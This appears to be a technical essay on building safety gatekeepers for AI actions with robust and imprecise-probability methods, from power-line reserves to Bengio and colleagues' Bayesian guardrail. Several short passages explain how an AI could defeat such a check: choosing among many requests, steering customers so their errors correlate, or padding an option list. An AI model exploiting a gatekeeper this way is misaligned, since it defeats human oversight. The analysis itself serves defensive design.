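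A modeller can separate the shared part of the error from the rest. Suppose the weather accounts for up to 0.10 MW of each customer's error, in the same direction for everyone, and individual habits account for up to 0.15 MW. The shared error requires a full reserve of 10 MW. Habits are independent, so a budget reduces the reserve for them from 15 MW to 4.6 MW. The total reserve is 14.6 MW, which leaves 5.4 MW for the AI. If 10,000 smaller customers drew the same total, the reserve for habits would fall to about 0.5 MW, but the reserve for the weather would stay at 10 MW.

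The AI may itself be a common cause of errors. If it controls the heating of 20 customers, or can persuade them to charge their cars at the same time, their errors are no longer random. The model then has to use the worst case for all 20, which takes 5 MW, and can apply a budget only to the remaining 80.

| What the model assumes | Tolerance | Reserve | Largest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers may be at their worst together | any below 1 | 25 MW | none |
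| Independent errors | 1% | 7.6 MW | 12.4 MW |
| Independent errors | 1 in 10,000 | 10.7 MW | 9.3 MW |
| The AI can steer 20 customers | 1% | 11.8 MW | 8.2 MW |
| Weather causes two-fifths of each error | 1% | 14.6 MW | 5.4 MW |

An AI can also defeat the bound by searching through possible requests. The 1% applies to a request chosen without knowledge of the errors. Suppose the AI can run the factory in any of 1,000 hours, and its training leads it to prefer hours when demand turns out higher than the gatekeeper's forecast. At 1% per hour, about ten of the 1,000 hours could be unsafe, and the AI might choose one of them every time.

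Protecting all 1,000 hours at once takes a reserve of only 12 MW, which leaves 8 MW for the AI. This reserve keeps the chance of overload in each hour to at most 1 in 100,000, so the chance that any of the hours is unsafe is at most 1%. The reserve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so a gatekeeper can cover a long list with little extra reserve. The gatekeeper can't use this method if the AI can find an option that nobody listed, or can change the errors as well as select among them.

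### Choosing the budget from data

Budgets remain popular with planners. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026), for example, uses one to set prices without assuming that demand for every product will be at its worst at the same time. Part of the appeal is that when the costs in a planning problem are uncertain, a budgeted version can be solved efficiently whenever the ordinary version can. Replacing the budget with a list of possible scenarios usually makes the problem *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

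*Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) says that after more than 20 years it is still "largely unknown" how to build a budgeted uncertainty set from data in a principled way. Most work takes the budget Γ and the parameter ranges as given.

In their own method, they start with a list of observed costs and look for a budgeted set that resembles it. They measure the resemblance by how much they have to scale up the observations to cover the set, and how much they have to scale up the set to cover the observations. In their illustration, these two factors are 1.18 and 1.32, so a plan made with the budgeted set has a worst-case cost at most 1.18 × 1.32 ≈ 1.56 times the lowest achievable on the observed data.

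A gatekeeper would need something different, because a factor of 1.56 may be acceptable for a delivery budget, but a power line has a fixed limit. The guarantee also covers only the observed scenarios, so it doesn't cover heat waves if the records contain none.

### When nature can choose again in every state

Errors have more chances to combine when an AI acts over many steps. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each action has a set of possible probability distributions over the next state instead of a single fixed distribution. Researchers imagine an opponent, called nature, that picks the worst distribution in the set.

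The set is *rectangular* if the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in every other state. Suppose a drone has to cross two valleys on a day when the wind blows steadily from either the east or the west. An east wind gives it a 1 in 15,000 chance of crashing in the first valley and none in the second. A west wind reverses these risks. Either way, the total chance of a crash is 1 in 15,000, which is within a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. A rectangular model also allows an east wind in the first valley and a west wind in the second, which can't happen when the wind is steady. This doubles the worst-case chance of a crash to about 1 in 7,500, so the gatekeeper blocks the flight.

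Engineers accept this looseness because rectangular models are easy to solve. Let h(s) be the worst-case probability of eventual harm from state s under a fixed policy. Then

h(s) = max over P in the set for s of Σ P(s′) h(s′),

where s′ runs over the possible next states. The verifier can start at the end of the task and work backwards, solving a small problem in each state.

A *coupled* set rules out the impossible combinations, but the worst case can then no longer be found one valley at a time, because nature's best choice in one depends on its choice in the other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a proof that finding the worst case is NP-hard for general sets, even when the policy is fixed. A method that always found it could also determine whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which is a standard hard problem. *Revisiting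 Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard in general.

A rectangular uncertainty set can be much larger than the coupled set it encloses. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball of possible errors with the smallest rectangular set around it. In the simplest case, where that set is a cube, the ball fills 79% of the space in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Most of the ten-dimensional cube is in its corners, where many errors are large at once.

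Comparing volumes overstates the effect on a guarantee, however. If harm depends on the sum of n errors, the worst corner of the cube is only √n times as bad as the worst point of the ball. That factor is about 3 in ten dimensions and 10 in a hundred, which is still enough to block a safe action.

Kumar and colleagues show that the usual proof of NP-hardness doesn't apply to such balls, because it needs sets with many separate flat faces. They split the ball into infinitely many rectangular sets with the same centre, and use this structure to derive algorithms for evaluating a policy. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that later work found a polynomial-time method for one kind of ball. Other methods handle more general coupled sets, but those that guarantee finding the true worst case need a great deal of computation.

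Coupling doesn't always tighten a bound. In one well-known family of coupled sets, the transitions in different states are fixed mixtures of a few shared distributions, and only the shared distributions are uncertain. Grand-Clément proves that if the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst case is the same as in the rectangular version. The shared distribution that is worst in one state is also worst in all the others, so requiring it to be the same in every state doesn't change the worst case. Coupling does tighten the bound for the drone, because the two valleys are dangerous in opposite winds.

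### Lightning that does not strike twice

Another approach brings Γ into sequential decisions. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, let nature depart from the forecast model at most D times. If departures are independent and m of them are expected, then with probability at least 1 − δ their number is at most

m + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

For a task of 100 days with a 5% chance of a departure each day, m is 5. The formula gives at most 13 departures with 99% confidence, and at most 18 with 99.99% confidence. A rectangular model would have to allow for 100.

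Mannor and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop that can hold 20 items and usually has about 10 customers a day, but has 20 on random rush days. Unsold stock costs money to keep, and the shop pays a penalty for every customer it can't serve. They simulated 100,000 runs of 100 days. A policy that allowed for roughly the expected number of rushes did about as well as one that knew their true probability. A policy that ignored rushes and one that prepared for a rush every day both did worse.

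How hard the problem is depends on what the AI can observe. If nature fixes its departures in advance and the AI never learns of them, the problem is NP-hard. If the AI sees each departure after it happens, the verifier only has to add a counter of the departures nature has left to the state, then work backwards as before with D + 1 copies of each state.

A storm or a market crash is easy to notice, so it can be counted. Grand-Clément questions how a decision-maker that sees only the next state could generally tell that the probabilities had changed. A small, persistent error in the model would be especially hard to count, and it would also violate the independence assumption.

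### Distributions close to a forecast

*Distributionally robust optimization* allows for errors in the probabilities themselves. The modeller starts with a forecast distribution P₀, usually estimated from data, and protects against every distribution within some distance ρ of it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) writes the problem in its usual form, which in slightly different notation is

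min over plans x of max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of the average loss of x under P.

Here D measures the distance between two distributions. The choice of D matters as much as the radius ρ, as the power line shows.

Some sets fix only the mean and variance. Suppose the model says that total demand has a mean of 80 MW and a standard deviation of 2.5 MW, the largest that 100 independent customers could produce. A classical inequality limits the probability of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations to 1/(1 + k²). Limiting the chance of overload to 1% therefore requires a k of 9.95 and a reserve of 24.9 MW, almost the full 25 MW. The reserve was only 7.6 MW when the model included the customers' independence, which the mean and variance alone do not capture.

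The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose P₀ says that demand will be exactly 80 MW. Moving a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 80 MW to the limit of 100 MW gives a distribution only 0.0001 × 20 = 0.002 MW, or 2 kW, from P₀. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, any radius above 2 kW therefore stops the gatekeeper from approving even a request for 0 MW. We can rarely estimate a distribution that precisely from data. If demand had a standard deviation of 2.5 MW, estimating its average to within 2 kW would take about 1.6 million independent hourly readings, or nearly 180 years of records.

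Power system planners face a related problem. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) warns that when a planning model includes rare extreme events, conventional sets of distributions can lead to excessive investment. As a remedy, it proposes combining the Wasserstein distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes.

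Sets based on such a divergence alone have the opposite weakness. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) explains that they require every distribution to cover the same outcomes as the forecast. If P₀ gives a heat wave zero probability, so does every distribution in the set, however large the radius. Wasserstein sets can include distributions that allow a heat wave, but they also admit many that are inconsistent with the data. The paper proposes letting a generative model, a program that learns to produce realistic examples, define which distributions are plausible.

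Another way to shrink the set is to use more data sources. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) builds a single set from several sources, each of which adds its own constraints. For the power line, the sources might be the customers' meter readings and the records of a neighbouring town.

The measured drawbacks of this kind of robustness have often been moderate. In a military logistics problem, *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) reports that robustness improved by 18 percentage points while cost rose by 2–7%. The plan didn't change below a radius of 0.2, and above 0.5 each further gain in robustness cost much more. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) describes an L-shaped beam that performed worse under its expected load as the set of distributions grew, but handled other loads better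 than designs made without this kind of robustness.

These planners aimed for good average performance under somewhat different conditions. A gatekeeper has to guard against rare disasters, so a radius that lowers a logistics planner's performance by a few percent could leave the gatekeeper with nothing to approve. A generative model can shrink the uncertainty set by excluding distributions that look unrealistic. But if the model was trained on records without a heat wave, it may also exclude heat waves, and the smaller set would no longer be sound.

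## Sets of probability distributions in place of bare worst cases

The sets that planners build around a forecast are examples of *credal sets*. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the modeller treats as possibly correct. It is usually convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. A modeller can also build one without a forecast, by writing down the probabilities that are well supported by evidence and giving a range for the rest.

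Suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the others are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Every distribution in the credal set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of green can be anything from 0 to 2/3. An event's *lower probability* is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the highest. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. Green has an upper probability of 2/3, so "not green" has a lower probability of 1/3.

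The gatekeeper's test already uses these ideas. An action is admissible if its upper probability of harm is at most θ. A model that lists possibilities without probabilities is the extreme case, in which the credal set contains every distribution over those possibilities.

### A heat wave of uncertain probability

Suppose the probability of a heat wave in the next hour is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.05. If the gatekeeper grants an AI's request for power, the line will overload with probability 0.5 in a heat wave and 0.01 otherwise. If h is the probability of a heat wave, the probability of an overload is

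0.5h + 0.01(1 − h) = 0.01 + 0.49h.

The probability is highest when h is 0.05, which gives an upper probability of about 0.035. This is below the tolerance of θ = 0.05, so the gatekeeper approves the request. A model that merely allows a heat wave must include h = 1, so its bound is 0.5 and the gatekeeper blocks the same request.

The range for h is wide, with an upper end 50 times its lower end, but the request would have passed with any upper end up to about 0.08. The lower end doesn't affect the decision. Like a budget of uncertainty, a credal set uses probabilities to make the worst case less severe, but it doesn't depend on having many independent errors.

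The modeller can leave other parts of the model open too. If nobody knows how the line behaves in a heat wave, its chance of overloading during one may be as high as 1. The upper probability then rises to 0.0595, which is slightly too high to approve the request, but it would pass if h were at most 0.04.

The limits still have to be correct. If the true probability of a heat wave were 0.1, the line would overload with probability 0.059, and the guarantee would be false. A stricter tolerance also requires much better evidence. At 1 in 10,000, even a line that never overloads in normal weather would need an upper limit on h of 1 in 5,000. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence from observation alone would take about 15,000 independent hours without a heat wave, and hours in the same summer are far from independent.

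Dalrymple argues that it is not always possible to assign a single probability to each possibility and average over them, because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, or even a natural meaning for "uniform".

### Learning from a weather warning

Peter Walley set out the theory of such sets in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The usual way to learn from evidence is to drop any distribution that gave the evidence zero probability and condition each of the others on the evidence.

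Suppose the weather service issues a warning before 80% of the hours with a heat wave and before 5% of the others. After a warning, the probability of a heat wave lies between 0.016 and 0.46. The upper probability of an overload is then 0.23, so the gatekeeper blocks the request. Without a warning, the probability of a heat wave lies between 0.0002 and 0.011, and the upper probability of an overload falls to 0.015. The gatekeeper therefore becomes stricter after a warning and more lenient without one, even though nobody chose a single value for h.

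### Choosing an action when the distributions disagree

The gatekeeper only separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. The AI still has to choose among the permitted actions, and the best choice may differ from one distribution to the next. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) gives the example of a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake has broken. If they are fifteen feet high, ten have broken, and the customer won't accept the delivery. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or give up some utility to open the box and check.

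With a single distribution, the choice depends on tiny differences in probability. If both heights are equally likely, checking has the highest expected value. The robot should continue if the lower height has a probability of 51%, and go back if the higher height has that probability.

The table shows the value of each action under the two hypotheses. An action's regret is how far it falls short of the best action under the same hypothesis.

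| Action | Value if one is broken | Value if ten are broken | Worst value | Worst regret | Worst weighted regret after good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,900 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

*Worst-case expected value* picks the action whose lowest expected value across the distributions is highest, so the robot goes back. *Maximality*, a rule associated with Walley, rejects an action only if some other action has a higher expected value under every distribution. No action here beats another under both hypotheses, so the rule permits all three, and the robot has to choose in some other way.

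Halpern and Leung propose *minimax weighted expected regret*, which Dalrymple's plan also cites. Each distribution gets a weight between 0 and 1. The rule multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, then picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Both weights start at 1, so the robot checks. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, which has probability 0.90 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Dividing both probabilities by 0.90 gives weights of 1 and 0.39, so the robot continues. The worst-case rule would still send it back, because the report doesn't change the number of broken cupcakes under either hypothesis.

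The gatekeeper's own test should not use weights, because if a hypothesis with a weight of 0.39 is true, multiplying its probability of harm by 0.39 understates the risk.

Regret also depends on which actions are available. Suppose that, before the good news, the robot gets a fourth option worth 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and −30,000 if ten are. The robot won't choose this option, but it raises the worst regret of checking to 14,999 while the worst regret of continuing stays at 10,000, so the robot continues instead of checking. An AI that writes the list of options could use this to steer the decision.

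The worst-case rule can give bad results when it is applied to a sequence of decisions one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses an example by Adam Elga with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. The rule rejects each bet on its own, although the two together are certain to win 5. A gatekeeper that checks actions one at a time could likewise block two actions that are safe together. To avoid this, it would have to check the combined plan.

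### A warning light that makes the gatekeeper less certain

New information can widen the range of probabilities given to an event, no matter what the information turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993.

Suppose a safety valve is stuck with probability 0.01. A light on the control panel is wired in one of two ways. Either it comes on when the valve is stuck, or it comes on when the valve works. Nobody knows which, so the model allows any probability q for the first wiring, independently of the state of the valve. If the light is on,

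P(stuck | on) = 0.01q / (0.01q + 0.99(1 − q)).

This takes every value from 0, when q is 0, to 1, when q is 1. The range is the same if the light is off. Before anyone looks at the light, the gatekeeper, with a tolerance of 0.02, approves an action that relies on the valve. Afterwards it blocks the action whether the light is on or off, so the extra sensor has made the guarantee vacuous.

Defenders of credal sets reply that the light is evidence for anyone who knows the wiring. Reasonable people who disagree about the wiring would draw opposite conclusions from the light, and the wide range of probabilities reflects that disagreement. This explains the effect, but the gatekeeper still can't approve the action.

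Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, explore avoiding dilation by either restricting the credal sets a reasonable person may start with or changing the update rule. Restricting the sets works well for the valve. If the first wiring has a probability of at least 0.9, the probability that the valve is stuck is at most 0.0011 when the light is off and at least 0.08 when it is on. The gatekeeper can then approve the action in the first case and block it in the second.

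Another solution is to evaluate a whole policy before observing the light. The policy "use the valve whatever the light shows" has a 0.01 probability of failure for every value of q, so a gatekeeper that certifies policies in advance would approve it, while one that updates on the light and then checks the next action would not.

### Sets that never learn

A credal set can also be so wide that no evidence narrows it, a problem called *belief inertia*. Suppose a cooling pump is either a bad model that fails in one hour out of 100 or a good one that fails in one out of 100,000. It then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance of this is about 0.00004 for a bad pump and 0.99 for a good one, so if x was the initial probability of a bad pump, the new one is

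0.00004x / (0.00004x + 0.99(1 − x)).

If x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the result. A distribution that initially assigns probability 1 to a bad pump still does, and a million more hours of data wouldn't change that.

This matters for the argument that sound models approve almost nothing. If soundness means including every distribution that nobody can rule out, the modeller may have to start with every possible distribution. In that case, no amount of data will make the gatekeeper less cautious.

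Walley accepted the result. He considered complete ignorance a trivial state of little practical use, and pointed out that sets of distributions close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. If x is at most 0.99, the probability of a bad pump after 1,000 hours is at most 0.0043. If x can be as high as 0.999999, the upper limit is still 0.98 after 1,000 hours, but it drops to about 0.002 after 2,000. The starting limit therefore matters less as data accumulate, though someone still has to choose and justify it.

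Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Other philosophers would discard starting distributions that made the evidence extremely improbable, much as a Bayesian guardrail ignores hypotheses below a plausibility cutoff. Halpern and Leung's weights have a similar effect without a sharp cutoff, because the weights of all but the distributions closest to the truth shrink towards zero as observations accumulate.

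This works only if the process that generates the data stays the same. Halpern and Leung warn against using their weights when, for example, each round uses a coin with a different bias. An AI whose actions change the world may be in a similar situation. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder also argues that inertia is a much more general problem for anyone who admits every distribution compatible with the evidence.

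### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Bayesian learning usually relies on *realizability*, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the system considers. This assumption can't hold exactly for an AI in the real world, which contains the AI itself and other systems at least as complex. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for this situation. It keeps worst-case reasoning but lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world.

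A hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of distributions over what the AI will observe. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set. For a household robot, one hypothesis might give precise probabilities for how objects move and leave people's behaviour open. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as one about objects and one about the robot's battery. The robot has to learn from experience which ones it can rely on.

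Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure how quickly an agent can learn to do this. For a true hypothesis M, let f(a) be the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a. The agent's regret after T rounds is

T × (highest f(a) of any action) − the agent's expected total reward,

in the worst environment consistent with M. The agent is therefore competing with someone who knows M and picks the action with the best guaranteed reward. Appel and Kosoy don't compare it with the best action in hindsight, because in some tasks regret measured that way grows exponentially with the length of the task.

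Their learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards. Because the algorithm sets the forecasts to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, no bettor can keep winning forever, and the forecasts can't stay wrong in these ways for long.

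For tasks divided into T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they prove that regret grows no faster than about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T. The best earlier bound shrank more slowly, in proportion to the cube root of 1/T. They also tighten a bound from Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) for a class of single-step choices, so that it grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses.

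These results show that an agent can learn without a complete model of the world, but they are far from a practical safety guarantee. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match its √T growth. The bounds can also be vacuous. With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, and all hidden factors set to 1, the bound on the average loss per episode is 2,000/√T. The guaranteed reward per episode is at most 1, so the loss can't exceed 1 either, and the bound is trivial for the first 4 million episodes.

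More importantly, a regret bound limits the average lost reward but not the probability of harm along the way. The proof for multi-step tasks also assumes that every episode starts afresh, which may not be possible after a real disaster.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. A "safe" world has only these rewards. In a "risky" world, the better lever also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both kinds of world possible without assigning them probabilities,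 while the ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each.

| Worlds in the test | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

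Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disasters that a badly mistaken Bayesian suffered, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times that of a Bayesian with accurate expectations. Each pull of the worse lever in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls in a run of 100. The agent almost never used the better lever, although that lever was nearly always harmless.

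An upper limit on the probability of a risky world would have changed this. Pulling a trapped lever loses 9.6 on average and pulling a harmless one gains 0.4. Once the agent knew which lever was better, worst-case reasoning would have favoured pulling it if the limit was below 4%. As with the heat wave, the modeller needs only a rough limit, but without one the agent has to assume the worst.

Infra-Bayesianism also deals with dilation by changing the update rule. Ordinary conditioning discards the outcomes an observation has ruled out. For each distribution, the infra-Bayesian rule records the value the agent's plan would have earned in those outcomes and adds it to the value of the outcomes still possible. The agent's later choices then agree with the best plan it could have made at the start. If that plan was to use the valve whatever the light showed, the agent still uses the valve after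 seeing the light.

### Programming languages for the unknown

Dalrymple notes that computer scientists trying to combine probability and nondeterminism in one programming language independently arrived at much the same mathematical sets as Kosoy and Appel. Such a language is a central aim of his programme, which the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) names "imprecise reachability probabilities" as the most critical feature to model. These are ranges for the probability that a system will reach a given state.

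Dalrymple's programme lists 22 theory teams. Sam Staton's project on probability is still active, while Kosoy's is closed. The teams are meant to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages in which people and AI systems can write sound over-approximations of many fields.

A world model for an electricity grid would be a large program that many people assemble from parts, so its result shouldn't depend on how they group the parts. But *noDice* (2026), which presents a language with both kinds of uncertainty, explains that combining the two naively can make the result depend on the grouping. Running step 1 and then steps 2 and 3 as a unit can give a different result from running steps 1 and 2 as a unit and then step 3.

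Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, solve the problem by giving each unknown a name. For the drone that crosses two valleys in a steady wind, the bound on the chance of a crash is exact if the program uses the same name for the wind in both valleys. With two names, the bound doubles, as it does in a rectangular model. Earlier methods had no names, so they could lose the connection between two parts of a program that depended on the same unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their way of combining parts never gives a larger credal set than the standard earlier method, and sometimes gives a smaller one.

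Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) have since turned the theory into a working language in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The language calculates from a program of a few lines that the robot succeeds in two attempts with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. If a programmer joins two parts that accidentally use the same name for different unknowns, the compiler rejects the program.

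Exact bounds are still hard to compute for large models, because the language checks every combination of the unknowns' extremes. With 30 unknowns, that is about a billion combinations. No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, because the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true.

Interval arithmetic needs only one pass through the compiled program, but the dependency problem can make its bounds too wide. For one small program whose expected score is always 0, it gives a range from −5 to 5. The language can also search for the worst case by improving a guess step by step. This is also fast, but it may stop before it reaches the true worst case, so a gatekeeper that relied on it could approve an unsafe action.

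## A Bayesian guardrail that trusts the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Someone has to choose the limits of a credal set, and if they are too wide, no evidence can narrow them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that instead uses data to narrow the hypotheses it considers. It gives each hypothesis about the world a probability, updates these probabilities as observations arrive, and judges every action by the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible. The guardrail uses a learned world model and is a version of the gatekeeper in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote.

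### A committee of theorists

Bengio and colleagues begin with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose there are ten members and the tolerance for harm, θ, is 0.1. Nine members put the probability that an action will cause harm at 0.001, and the tenth puts it at 0.5. The average is about 0.05, so a guardrail that averages the estimates approves the action. If the tenth member is right, the true probability is about ten times the average. Using the highest estimate avoids this mistake, because the correct member's estimate can't be higher.

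This rule lets any member veto an action, and a large enough committee will include somebody who expects disaster from every action. The guardrail therefore has to consider how plausible each member's hypothesis is. In Bayesian statistics, a hypothesis starts with a *prior* probability. Its *posterior* probability, after the data arrive, is proportional to the prior times the probability of those data under the hypothesis.

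### Data from an unchanging source

The simplest guarantee, Proposition 3.3, assumes that observations are drawn independently from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm that the hypothesis predicts, and picks the hypothesis with the largest product. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is at most what this hypothesis predicts.

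The proof uses the fact that, with enough data, the true hypothesis becomes and remains the most probable one. Let T be the true hypothesis and C the chosen one. For each hypothesis, let p be its posterior probability and h the probability of harm it predicts.

1. p(T) × h(C) ≥ p(C) × h(C), because T is the most probable hypothesis.
2. p(C) × h(C) ≥ p(T) × h(T), because C has the largest product.
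3. So p(T) × h(C) ≥ p(T) × h(T), and dividing by p(T) gives h(C) ≥ h(T).

Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 2/3 and predicts harm with probability 0.02, while its only rival has a posterior of 1/3 and predicts harm with probability 0.5. The rival has the larger product of posterior and harm probability, so the bound is 0.5, which is 25 times too high. More data will correct this. With each observation, the log of the ratio of the true hypothesis's posterior to the rival's grows on average by a fixed amount, which depends on how differently the two hypotheses predict the data. If that amount is 0.05, the bound drops to 0.02 after about 50 observations.

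The proposition doesn't give the number of observations needed, so developers can't tell when the guarantee starts to hold. It also rarely applies to an AI that acts, because the AI's actions affect what it observes next.

### Data that depend on what the AI does

Two further guarantees hold for any kind of data. They rely on the fact that observations are rarely strong evidence against the hypothesis that produced them.

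Suppose a coin is fair, but under a rival hypothesis it lands heads 90% of the time, and both hypotheses start with a probability of 0.5. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis, so W starts at 2. Heads would lower that posterior to 0.36 and raise W to 2.8. Tails would raise the posterior to 0.83 and lower W to 1.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average of W after the toss is still 2.

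Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a *supermartingale*. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the share had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could expect a profit by buying it and waiting for that price. Likewise, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

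The weaker of the two guarantees, Proposition 4.3, follows directly. If q is the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ max over all hypotheses of p × h / (δq).

This bound is often vacuous. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, dividing by δq means multiplying by 20,480. More data may not help, because even if the posterior of the true hypothesis eventually reaches 1, the bound is still 20,480 times the true probability of harm. An action that causes harm once in 10,000 times then gets a bound of about 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To meet a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the action would have to cause harm less than once in about 205 million times.

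The stronger guarantee, Proposition 4.5, uses a plausibility cutoff, α. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps one only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δq, the true hypothesis stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability predicted by any hypothesis in the set.

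This bound never exceeds 1, and it can become exact once the false hypotheses are excluded. But with 1,024 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 1 in 20,000 can still block an action. If a false hypothesis starts with the same probability as the true one and loses 0.05 nats per observation, as in the earlier example, the guardrail needs about 200 observations to exclude it.

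Developers can't simply choose a higher cutoff. Bengio and colleagues give a case in which a misleading first observation, which occurs with probability δ, permanently lowers the true hypothesis's posterior probability to about δq. A guarantee that covers such cases needs a cutoff about that low.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its paying features that are on, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, one for each possible list.

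The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4.1. This happens on about 46% of pulls for an arm with an average reward of 4, 13% for an arm with an average of 3, and 2% for an arm with an average of 2. The arms with the highest average rewards are the most dangerous, as in a business where profit conflicts with safety.

The agent prefers arms it expects to give high rewards, but chooses partly at random. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail blocks all ten arms. The table summarizes the results of 10,000 episodes with different tolerances.

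| Guardrail | Probability of harm it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true one | Almost no deaths at strict tolerances, many at a tolerance of 0.1 |
| Averaging | The average over all hypotheses, weighted by posterior | No deaths at strict tolerances, frequent deaths at looser ones |
| Proposition 3.3 | That of the hypothesis with the largest product | Very cautious, although its assumptions don't hold here |
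| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | The highest in a large set | Blocks almost every action, so there are few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | The highest in a smaller set | About as good as averaging, sometimes safer and sometimes not |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | That of roughly the most probable hypothesis alone | Rarely blocks anything, and deaths are frequent |

Even the cheating guardrail lets many agents die at a tolerance of 0.1, because the tolerance applies to each pull. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

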